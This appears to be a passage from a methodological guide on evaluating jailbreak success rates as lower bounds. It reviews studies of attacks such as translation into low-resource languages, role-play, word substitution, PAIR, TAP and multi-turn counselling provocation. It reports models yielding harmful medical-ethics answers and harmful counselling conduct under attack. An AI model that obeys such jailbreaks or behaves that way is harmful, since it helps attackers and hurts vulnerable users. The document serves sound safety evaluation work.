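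Mu points out that each set of labels comes from a paper that also proposed one of the six judges, so the labels and that judge may rest on the same assumptions about what success means. JADES comes from the same paper as JailbreakQR, but it also came first on the other set, so shared assumptions probably don't explain its lead. Both sets are in English and neither covers a specialised field, where recognising a useful answer is harder.

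### Picking the attack that fools the judge

Evaluators who want the highest lower bound report the attack with the highest measured success rate. If the judge's error rate differs between attacks, this may be the attack whose failures the judge most often counts as successes.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a clear example of a measured rate that is not a lower bound. They ran eight published attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the replies in three ways, using a refusal check, a trained classifier, and a language model that followed StrongReject's scoring instructions. The refusal check counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases.

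Translating the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the refusal check (96.0%) but the lowest under the StrongReject-style judge (2.7%). Of the 50 selected replies that the researchers read from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English. An evaluator who used the refusal check and reported the best attack would have wrongly published 96% as a lower bound.

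Choosing the attack on one set of goals and scoring it on another wouldn't have helped. This removes the effect of luck, but the refusal check would still have misclassified the translated replies on the new goals.

An evaluator also can't guard against overcounting by always using the strictest judge, because no judge is strictest for every attack. For a science-fiction role-play, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while the StrongReject-style judge counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues note that identifying which judge is wrong in such disagreements requires independent labels for individual replies.

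Search attacks carry an additional risk if the same judge guides the search and scores the result, because the search may find replies that the judge counts as successes but that don't help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues used the same language model to help with two of the attacks and to judge the final results. One of these attacks, which rephrases requests persuasively, scored 100% on the model Vicuna with that judge and 18% with the classifier. The judge guided the search only in the other attack, PAIR, which scored lower with that judge than with the classifier. The experiment therefore doesn't prove the effect, but using a separate judge for the final score is an easy precaution.

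### Harmless requests on the list

The measured rate can be too high even when the judge labels every reply correctly, because the list of attacker goals may include requests that nobody needs to refuse. Suppose 10 of the bookshop's 100 requests ask who wrote the novel rather than who committed the murder. If the assistant answers those 10 and refuses the rest, the measured rate is 10%, even though the assistant hasn't revealed any endings.

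Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a widely cited 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. When asked directly, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall and with 80% to 94% of those in some categories. The choice of requests explained much of this high compliance. The adult content category, for instance, included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

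They then compared each of the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model was able to do something instead of asking it to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If only clear violations count, no attack could score above 10% on that list. In Chu and colleagues' published sample answers, Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly a violation.

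A high baseline rate is therefore a reason to reread the list before drawing conclusions about the model, while a low one gives some reassurance about the list. Outside experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, because the same procedures can have legitimate uses. Timm and colleagues reply that, when asked directly, the models almost always refused these requests and classed nearly all of them as harmful. This is decent evidence that developers mean their models to refuse such requests, but weaker evidence that answering them would do harm, because models also refuse some harmless questions.

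An evaluator can calculate the rate with and without borderline requests. If the bound holds only when they are included, it depends on a policy judgement that readers may not share.

### Attempts the attacker doesn't have

By the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, a success rate over many tries can be far higher than a rate over one. The 392 tries in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised came from Generation Exploitation, a method in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings, took eight replies from each and counted a request as broken if the most promising of the 392 replies succeeded. On Llama 2 13B Chat, this gave a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, which got one reply per request. They concluded that their method was more effective.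 Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two figures measure different things, as if a drug trial compared two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

A repeat of the experiment tested how much the settings mattered, using 49 replies to each request at each setting. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% for almost all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

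This can happen because the average success rate on a single try doesn't determine the success rate over many tries. For example, two assistants might each spoil 20% of novels on a single try. If one always spoils the same 20 novels out of 100, 49 tries still give 20%. If the other has a one-in-five chance of spoiling any novel on each try, 49 tries give almost 100%. Increasing the randomness of Llama 2's settings made it more like the second assistant, because its chance of complying fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero for others. For the same reason, an evaluator can't calculate the 49-try rate by putting the average single-try rate into the formula.

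Many published jailbreaks do no better than simply repeating the request. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% by repeating the same requests without a jailbreak, which is barely lower than 88%, though the two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 83% also isn't the share of harmful requests that the model answered, because the list includes harmless questions.

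A rate over K tries is a lower bound only for an attacker who has K tries and the same access. The 83% came from an unusually random setting, which someone running their own copy of the model can choose but a customer using a chat window usually can't. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may also stop its users long before the fiftieth try.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) avoid the confusion by reporting two numbers. They take ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and score each reply between 0 and 1. The mean score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, estimates the expected score of a single try. The highest score, which they call its success, is the best result from ten tries. They consider a single reply too unreliable for either purpose, and note that some versions of GPT-4 varied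 their answers even with randomness set to zero.

### False positives over many attempts

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, they add up over many tries as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with an error rate of 1% and 50 tries, the evaluator would report a success rate of 39.5% for a model that never complied. With FAR.AI's pooled error rate of 2.3%, the figure would be about 69%. The effect is probably smaller in practice because mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one reply to a request will tend to misread similar ones. Even so, a judge accurate enough for one try per goal may be too inaccurate for fifty.

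Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows both problems. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times without a jailbreak, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models at home. With one reply per request, all three of their judges had measured 0%. With 100 replies, the refusal check measured 100%, the classifier 80% and the StrongReject-style judge 50%.

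The 100% means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. If the refusal check wrongly passed one reply in twenty, 100 tries per request would produce a false success for more than 99% of requests.

The 50% is also uncertain, because nobody had validated that judge for this use. One of the researchers read through replies and estimated, without written criteria, that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. This estimate is compatible with the earlier 0%. If each reply had a 0.5% chance of being a real success, about 39% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 tries, but a single round of 50 requests would usually produce no successes. If the manual estimate is roughly right, 42% is a fair lower bound for someone who runs the model at home and repeats each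 request 100 times, but not for someone who gives up after the first refusal.

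## What changes in a specialised domain

An evaluator can often reuse a jailbreak in another field with little change, because a role-play that hides a question about chemistry can hide one about medicine too. But the evaluator has to rebuild the attacker goals and the rule for success for each field, and check that disguising each request hasn't changed its meaning. Some fields also take more expertise to judge. Anyone who has read a novel can tell whether the bookshop's assistant has named the right culprit, but far fewer people can tell whether a reply about a toxin would help somebody use it, or whether a toxicologist might have a good reason to ask.

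### Choosing goals with experts

A request belongs on the list only if the model ought to refuse it. Doctors, chemists and security engineers ask about dangerous things every day, so a frightening topic isn't enough to qualify a request. For the technical half of FAR.AI's 360 goals, Timm and colleagues wanted requests that would be harmful whoever made them, and avoided any that would become ordinary questions once the bad intention was left out. For example, a bookshop customer might say they want to cheat in a quiz and ask who wrote a novel. The question is harmless without the part about cheating, whereas asking for the murderer's name breaks the shop's rule whatever the reason.

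The team divided each of its five domains into six subdomains and jailbroke an open model to write 15 candidate goals for each subdomain. The same model then removed stated intentions and innocent framings from the goals. Three other open models rated the results, because proprietary models often refused to. The team picked six goals per subdomain, 180 in all, and sent them to outside experts.

Two experts independently rated each goal on whether it made scientific sense, whether an answer would do more harm than ordinary professional information, and whether someone could make the request sound innocent without changing its content. If a goal fell short on any of these, the team revised it using the experts' suggestions.

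The experts largely approved of the goals in biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear weapons. In chemistry and explosives, they disagreed about whether requests made sense and whether answering them would do harm, although both experts usually gave at least a medium rating. They commented that a request in these fields is easier to read as legitimate when it states no intention. So the step meant to make the requests harmful in themselves probably also made some of them ambiguous.

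The models' own ratings of these goals as harmful are weaker support than they seem, because Timm and colleagues counted a blocked request as a rating of "harmful". Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every goal when the team asked directly, so its ratings may show only that the filters are broad.

The other 180 goals, which state a harmful purpose openly and had no expert review, better protect the results against the experts' doubts. Each domain has 36 goals of each kind, and a universal jailbreak has to succeed on 54 of the 72. Even if it succeeds on all 36 technical goals, it still needs 18 of the plain ones. If a chemist rejected every technical goal, the measured success rate of a universal jailbreak in chemistry would therefore fall from at least 75% to at least 50%, which is still high.

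The threshold also allows an attack to count as universal even if it fails on 18 goals, which is the number of technical goals in three whole subdomains. A lower bound for chemical weapons as a field may therefore not hold for a particular kind of chemical request.

### Deciding what a useful answer contains

A judge also needs to know what a harmful answer would look like. Timm and colleagues collected ten answers to each goal from their jailbroken open model, discarded those that didn't comply, and merged the main points of the rest into a checklist. They scored replies only on the points that would help an attacker, not on harmless background. A reply that explained why a substance is dangerous, but not how to make it, would score nothing.

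To pass this part of the scoring, a reply had to contain at least half of the harmful points. This is stricter than checking whether the model refused, but it depends heavily on the answers used to make the checklist. Another model could score well by repeating the open model's mistakes, and a correct answer that used a different method could fail. This may be one reason why the judge missed a third of the successes in biology, although the people who labelled those successes weren't biologists.

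An expert could write the checklist instead, but this would cost more and require the evaluator to store a list of correct answers to dangerous questions. It would be cheaper to have experts review a sample of the checklists and the replies that passed.

### Keeping the request intact

Disguising a question can change what it asks. The method Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used to build the medical safety test in *CARES* shows how this can happen. They had four language models write 6,400 prompts across eight principles, such as patient privacy and health misinformation, and four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Removing near-duplicates left 5,340. They then rewrote each prompt in three ways and kept the originals and rewrites that passed their checks, more than 18,000 in total.

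They chose the three rewriting methods because they were widely used and because each hides the request differently:

- Indirect questioning breaks the request into steps or makes it vague, which hides the intention.
- Word substitution replaces sensitive words with harmless ones and gives the model a key, which gets past filters that look for keywords.
- Role-play puts the request in a story, an academic discussion or a hypothetical case. Chen and colleagues call this one of the most versatile and effective strategies.

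These are good reasons for calling the set representative in coverage and perhaps realism, but they don't show that the attacks are strong.

GPT-4 and human reviewers checked that the rewritten prompts kept their original intent, but one of the paper's examples seems to have lost it. The original asks how to commit billing fraud in a hospital without being caught. The indirect version asks which administrative practices might accidentally inflate insurance claims, which an honest auditor could ask. A helpful answer wouldn't necessarily help with fraud, but the evaluator would count it as unsafe. Enough prompts like this would push the measured rate above the worst-case rate.

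To avoid the same problem, FAR.AI told its labellers to mark an attempt as a failure if the jailbreak had distorted or oversimplified the goal, even if the model had answered in detail. The labeller therefore has to compare the reply with the original request, and in a technical field may need some expertise to notice what has changed.

Every model in the CARES comparison had a lower safety score on disguised prompts than on direct ones. Indirect questions and role-play got past refusals more often than word substitution did. The safety score also falls when a model refuses harmless questions, so it isn't an attack success rate. If the four levels of harm were equally common, a model that refused everything would score 75% and one that answered everything would score 25%. The score also includes partial credit for a cautious answer to a moderately harmful prompt.

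An evaluator can get a lower bound from this test by taking only the clearly harmful prompts, calculating the share that the model answers under each rewriting method, and using the highest share. Chen and colleagues tested models on 9,000 of the prompts. An even split across four levels of harm and four prompt styles gives about 560 prompts per combination, enough for a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The bound would apply to an attacker who uses that method, as long as the rewritten prompts are still requests for the same thing as the originals.

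### A small test of medical ethics

A much smaller study by Huang, Cao and colleagues, *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (January 2026), reported a more dramatic result. They tested seven models on eight themes in medical ethics, including organ trading, medical bribery and concealing a positive HIV test. When asked directly, nearly all the models refused or explained the ethical and legal risks, and the researchers describe the baseline rate as approaching 0%.

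They then wrote three role-play scenarios for each theme, each at least two turns long, and kept the dialogues consistent across models. This made 24 attacks per model and 168 in total. They judged 138 of the 168 responses harmful, a rate of 82.1%. Their per-model rates imply 143 harmful responses and their per-theme rates imply 139, so the total may be off by a few, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

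The 82.1% is an average over seven models, so it isn't a lower bound for any one of them. The rates for individual models were very different:

| Model | Harmful responses out of 24 | One-sided 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 9 (38%) | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 15 (63%) | 44% |
| Doubao | 23 (96%) | 82% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | 24 each (100%) | 88% |

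The lower limits come from the same binomial calculation as in the bookshop test, which treats the 24 attacks as independent. That is generous, because three attacks share each theme. Even so, 24 attacks are plenty to show that a model is vulnerable when nearly all of them succeed, though far too few to show that a model is safe. If Huang and colleagues asked each model one direct question per theme, a model that refused all eight could still have a true baseline rate of up to 31%.

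The result also depends on what counts as harmful. Huang and colleagues scored responses on a seven-level scale and counted the four worst levels as successful attacks. Two of the four cover general information that would be hard to act on. If only detailed, actionable answers count, the rate falls to 72.6%. The lower figure is probably more useful to somebody worried about organ traffickers, while the higher one might be more useful to a hospital that wants its assistant to avoid such conversations.

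A question about ordinary professional work in one country can be about a crime in another. One of the eight themes is finding out the sex of a fetus, which Chinese law forbids for non-medical reasons but which is routine in many other countries. Another is commercial surrogacy, which is legal in some places. An evaluator outside China might remove both themes. Based on Huang and colleagues' rates for each theme, this would leave 104 harmful responses out of 126, or 83%. The result would still hold because the attacks worked about equally well on every theme.

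Huang and colleagues also attacked the models with requests about making bombs, which the models resisted better. The researchers suggest that developers' training data contains many clear examples about bombs but only scattered and inconsistent ones about medical ethics. If so, a good result on a general list of harmful requests is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in a field that developers have given less attention.

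### Failures that general attacks miss

In mental-health counselling, the model can do harm without anybody making a harmful request. A counsellor who gradually persuades a client that everything is the client's own fault may never say anything a filter would block. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of failure. It combined seven kinds of harm, such as blaming the client, encouraging dependence and making clients doubt their own experience, with four roles the model can play. The roles depend on whether the model starts the harm or goes along with the client, and whether its part is direct or indirect. The combinations give 28 harmful behaviours.

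A language model played the client, using 58 profiles based on how cognitive behavioural therapy models clients' beliefs. Conversations lasted up to ten turns. If the model under test didn't behave harmfully enough, another program revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. The search kept the worst conversation found for each of the 28 behaviours, so it would look for new kinds of failure instead of repeating an easy one.

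Lee and colleagues compared this with three general attack methods on eight models. The three methods were PAIR; TAP, which explores several branches of rewrites at once; and X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the models.

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 1.4% | 31.5% |
| PAIR | 24.0% | 51.6% |
| MHSafeEval, first attempt only | 52.9% | 87.3% |
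| X-Teaming | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| MHSafeEval, with revisions | 91.4% | 99.7% |

The full method did better than X-Teaming on every model. An evaluator who ran only PAIR would have found a lower bound of at most 52% for models that failed more than 90% of the time under the specialised test. Lee and colleagues had also adapted the general methods by giving them the target behaviour, the scoring scale, an example and the client's profile. The general methods would probably have done worse without that help.

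PAIR and TAP do badly partly because they are designed to extract an answer to one request. Suppose a bookshop customer guesses one suspect after another, and the assistant becomes a little more enthusiastic as the guesses get closer. It never names the murderer or answers a forbidden question, but by the tenth message the customer knows who the murderer is. An evaluator who tests only disguised requests for the murderer's name won't find this weakness, however many they try.

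Knowledge of the field accounts for only part of the difference, however. Lee and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and tested three of the models again:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.8% | 91.6% | 98.0% |
| Without the counsellor roles | 85.8% | 28.3% | 77.5% |
| Without conversations of several turns | 50.4% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

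Limiting the attack to one turn reduced its success the most on all three models. Removing the roles reduced it nearly as much on Llama but much less on the other two. X-Teaming's good results fit this pattern, since it also uses conversations. So an evaluator entering a new field might gain a lot by letting attacks run as long as a real conversation would, and should then ask specialists what else can go wrong.

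The rates above 90% warrant caution. The judge scored severity from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more counted as a failure. Some of the paper's level 2 examples are mild. In one, a client doubts that an overdose is dangerous, and the counsellor asks an open question instead of correcting them. Trained annotators agreed least about behaviours of this kind. GPT-4o-mini played the client, revised the attacks and judged the results, so the search may have found conversations that this judge scores as more severe than other judges would.

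If the judge's labels are correct, the rates are lower bounds for somebody who deliberately provokes the model and can try again after each unsuccessful attempt. They don't estimate how often an ordinary client would come to harm. Refusals are a poor measure of safety in this field, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 86% and still failed 97% of the time.

### Why lower bounds cannot rank domains

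Suppose the bookshop starts selling spy novels, and its assistant must keep the traitor's name secret too. The best tested jailbreak succeeds on 20% of the detective novels and 40% of the spy novels. These results don't show that the assistant protects murderers' names better than traitors' names, because they are only lower bounds on the worst-case rates. The worst-case rates could be 90% for detective novels and 45% for spy novels, or 25% and 95%. To rank the two, the shop would need an upper bound for one that is below the lower bound for the other, and attacks can't provide upper bounds.

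In the counselling test, MiMo V2 Flash produced toxic language in 27% of first attempts and false statements in 58%, so it seemed much worse at avoiding false statements than toxic language. With revisions, the rates were 94% and 93%. For GPT-3.5, the order reversed. Its rate for toxic language rose from 39% to 67% with revisions, while its rate for false statements rose from 28% to 75%. Sampling error might explain the GPT-3.5 reversal, but it probably doesn't explain why the gap for MiMo V2 Flash shrank from 31 points to one.

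Running the same attacks in every field compares only how well the model resists those attacks in each field. Even that comparison can mislead if the judge is more accurate in some fields than others. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If an attack really worked on 60% of biology goals and 50% of cyber goals, the success rates measured by this judge would average 40% for biology and 44% for cyber.

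FAR.AI's domain results are still informative because some of the differences are so large. Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker with their toolkit would spend on model access before finding a universal jailbreak. They assumed the attacker would try random variants on a few goals, then test the promising ones on about a hundred goals. They also recorded how often filters blocked direct requests before the model produced an answer.

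| Domain | Grok 4.5: direct requests blocked | Grok 4.5: estimated cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: direct requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Biology is the exception for both models. The team found no universal biology jailbreak for either, so $14,200 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would spend if one exists. The filters are an obvious explanation, since they blocked most biology requests and few others. This fits Davies's account of the AI Security Institute's own tests, in which robustness varies a lot between domains and improves with targeted investment, such as separate classifiers for harmful conversations. But blocking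 many direct requests isn't enough to make a domain hard to jailbreak. Grok's filter blocked 39% of chemistry requests, and chemistry was still the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok. The team found no universal chemistry jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its filters blocked only about 1% of chemistry requests.

A single overall score can hide an improvement in one domain. Between two versions of Grok, the number of expert-built universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten to zero, while the other domains did not improve. Under random search, the total number of universal jailbreaks rose, so somebody who saw only that total would conclude that the new version was less secure and miss the improvement in biology.

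The zero means only that no variant succeeded on as many as 54 of the 72 biology goals (75%), so one of them could have succeeded on 50. In principle, the best attack's success rate might have fallen only from just above 75% to just below it. A larger drop is more likely, because all ten jailbreaks stopped qualifying, but the counts don't show how large it was.

The ranking of domains hardly matters to most attackers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave's team kept the domains separate because they involve different people, since those who write ransomware don't usually build bombs. A bomb-maker gains nothing from a model's weakness in cyber. A developer deciding where to spend money on defences has to compare domains, and should probably give more weight to how much harm a successful jailbreak would do than to small differences between lower bounds.

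### Whether compliance is useful help

If the bookshop's assistant complies with a jailbreak but names the wrong murderer, the customer gains nothing. A jailbreak could cause such mistakes, for example by forcing the model to work in code or by garbling the question. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. Experts can't easily grade answers to dangerous questions, so the team used harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse these questions by instructing them to, by giving them extra training, or by rewording sums to be about alarming things such as bombs. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers.

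The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under a jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 40% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced the models' accuracy by very different amounts. One that fills the prompt with examples of compliance caused almost no loss, while methods that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The refusal training can't have caused this loss, because the best jailbreaks restored nearly all of the model's ability.

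The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, can change which attack gives the best lower bound. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to answer 90% of requests with a tax of 92%, and another gets it to answer 50% with no tax. If the model normally gets 80% right, the first produces correct answers to about 6% of requests and the second to 40%. An evaluator who reported only the jailbreak with the higher compliance rate would choose the first, even though it is nearly useless to an attacker.

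More recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mainly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

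| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to bioweapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

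Most of the remaining loss for Opus comes from CloningScenarios. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%. The jailbroken Opus scores higher than the normal Haiku on every test, so an attacker who can choose between models would often do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different attacks as well as different models. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that insert the question, sometimes in code, into a fixed template. They didn't test attacks like PAIR or TAP, in which a language model rewrites the request and may change its content. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent such changes in TAP and one version of PAIR by telling the rewriting model to preserve the question's content. It isn't clear whether a stronger target model would reduce the jailbreak tax on these attacks, because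 even a capable model can't answer a question that the rewriting model has accidentally removed.

Multiple-choice questions also make the loss look smaller than it is. Someone guessing among the four options in WMDP Bio would score 25%. Subtracting that first raises Haiku's loss on this test from 33% to 47%, although Opus's is still only about 3%. Zhu and colleagues also often gave the model the answer options in plain text after it had reasoned about the coded question, whereas a real attacker doesn't have any options to give.

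Jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks reduced its average score by 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. The losses ranged from 2% to 76%, and the model often stopped using the cipher it had been told to use. The losses might be smaller if an attacker adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks.

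Timm and colleagues cite this study for the claim that the tax disappears as models improve. The claim is roughly right for short questions and template attacks, but the evidence from longer tasks doesn't support it yet. Still, Zhu and colleagues are right that developers shouldn't count on the tax to protect them. One automated attack in their study got past Anthropic's biology filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, and under that attack the same models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on the harmless question sets.

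An evaluator can measure how much the jailbreaks in a particular test reduce the model's accuracy (the "jailbreak tax") by applying them to harmless technical questions with known answers. This assumes that accuracy falls by a similar amount on harmful questions, which is hard to verify. The same loss of accuracy may also hinder a novice more than an expert, because the expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again.

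## How the results should be reported

A valid lower bound can still mislead readers if the evaluator doesn't explain what it applies to. If the bookshop's evaluator reports only that "jailbreaks succeeded 20% of the time", readers can't tell whether 20% is an average or the best attack's score, whether the assistant's filter was on, or how many tries each novel got.

Readers may also draw conclusions of very different strength from the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. Saying that a jailbreak extracted 20 of 100 endings is a descriptive claim about the test. Saying that it would extract about a fifth of the endings in the whole catalogue is an inferential claim, which depends on how the evaluator picked the novels. Saying that the assistant protects endings badly is an evaluative claim, which also depends on what the shop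 should expect of the assistant.

### What to include

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Applying the result to attackers with less access or fewer resources |
| Model version, filters, settings and test dates | Treating a result for the bare model, or for last year's version, as a result for the current product |
| Classes of attack and how the evaluator selected them | Assuming that the set includes every known attack, or the strongest ones |
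| Attempts per goal | Comparing a rate over one try with a rate over fifty |
| Baseline rate | Blaming jailbreaks for answers the model gives anyway |
| Success rate of each attack, of the best attack and of all combined | Mistaking an average for the worst case |
| Judge's error rates in each domain | Mistaking the judge's errors for differences between models or domains |
| Uncertainty intervals | Treating a difference of two or three goals as meaningful |
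| What the evaluator didn't test | Assuming that the model resists attacks nobody tried |

The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the small open model Vicuna with a science-fiction role-play and with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. The role-play succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, and the rewriting method succeeded on 64% with up to 25. With up to five replies each, the role-play rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The researchers had also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not be the only cause. They recommend reporting success rates at several limits on attempts, along with baseline rates for a single direct request and for as many direct requests as the attack had attempts.

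The judge's error rates can change what a result means. Maple and colleagues compared the judge in the MLCommons test with human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of violating replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as violations. With those error rates, the measured violation rate would be about 38% for a model that never gave a violating reply, but the measured rate under attack in the benchmark was only 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Without knowing that share, readers can't treat 18.65% as a reliable lower bound. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in grades that compare each system with a reference system.

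An evaluator who wants only a lower bound can often avoid this problem by having people who know the field read every reply that the judge counted as a success.

### Wording for high, low and zero results

| Result | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| High | "At least one of these three jailbreaks succeeded on 62 of 100 requests. An attacker who can try all three would succeed on at least 53% of such requests (95% confidence)." |
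| Low | "The best of these three jailbreaks succeeded on 3 of 100 requests. Other attacks may succeed much more often." |
| Zero | "None of these attacks succeeded on any of the 100 requests. This result does not limit how often other attacks would succeed." |

In the first example, the number after "at least" is the lower confidence limit, not the measured rate of 62%.

When reporting a low success rate, the evaluator should leave out the word "only", because readers may then treat the number as an upper limit. A person should also check each successful jailbreak, because three mistakes by the judge could account for the whole result.

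If there are no successes, the evaluator can add that any one attack chosen in advance probably has a true success rate below about 3%. That limit rises to about 4.5% if the judge misses a third of successes, as FAR.AI's judge did in biology.

The evaluator shouldn't call the model "robust", even with a qualification. Timm and colleagues accurately conclude that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were "robust to all jailbreaks tested", but a headline that shortens this to "robust" makes a very different claim. It would be better to write "none of these attacks succeeded", which is harder to shorten into something false.

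### A good paragraph and a misleading one

The bookshop's evaluator could report the test like this:

> On 3 September, the testers attacked version 2.1 of the bookshop's assistant with its filter on and its normal settings. They acted as a customer who has only the chat window and sends up to three separate messages about each novel. They drew 100 novels at random from the catalogue. When they asked directly, once per novel, the assistant named the culprit in 2. They then tried three published jailbreaks once per novel: a role-play, a translation and an encoding. They had picked these in advance to cover three mechanisms, without checking which was strongest. The jailbreaks succeeded on 20, 12 and 9 novels, and at least one succeeded on 31. Two people read every reply that the scoring program had counted as a spoiler and confirmed them all. A customer who used the role-play would get at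 least 12% of the endings, and one who tried all three jailbreaks would get at least 23% (95% confidence for each figure, with the first corrected for picking the best of three). The testers did not try long conversations, automated searches or attacks designed for this filter, any of which might work better.

Here is a misleading version of the same results:

> Independent tests confirm that the bookshop's assistant is robust to jailbreaks. It blocked 86% of attacks, and fewer than one in seven attempts to extract an ending will succeed.

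The arithmetic is correct, since 41 of the 300 attempts succeeded, or 13.7%. The trouble comes from the wording and from what the paragraph leaves out:

| Misleading version | Problem |
|---|---|
| "robust to jailbreaks" | The testers tried only three jailbreaks, and each of them worked on some novels. |
| "blocked 86% of attacks" | The average hides the best jailbreak's 20% and the 31% for all three combined. |
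| "fewer than one in seven attempts … will succeed" | This turns a lower bound into an upper bound and a past result into a promise. |
| No version, date or settings | Readers may apply the result to a later version or to one without the filter. |
| No list of untested attacks | Readers may assume that the testers tried everything a customer could. |

### A government report and a developer's figure

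*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers many of the items on the list. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious cyber requests and gave them to each model, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of the requests in both cases.

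CAISI describes the tested system carefully. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and warned that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. It tested the US models in this comparison with the filters that the public gets.

It also uses the term "lower bound" correctly. The jailbreak tests use only prompts. Someone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, so the result is a lower bound for them too.

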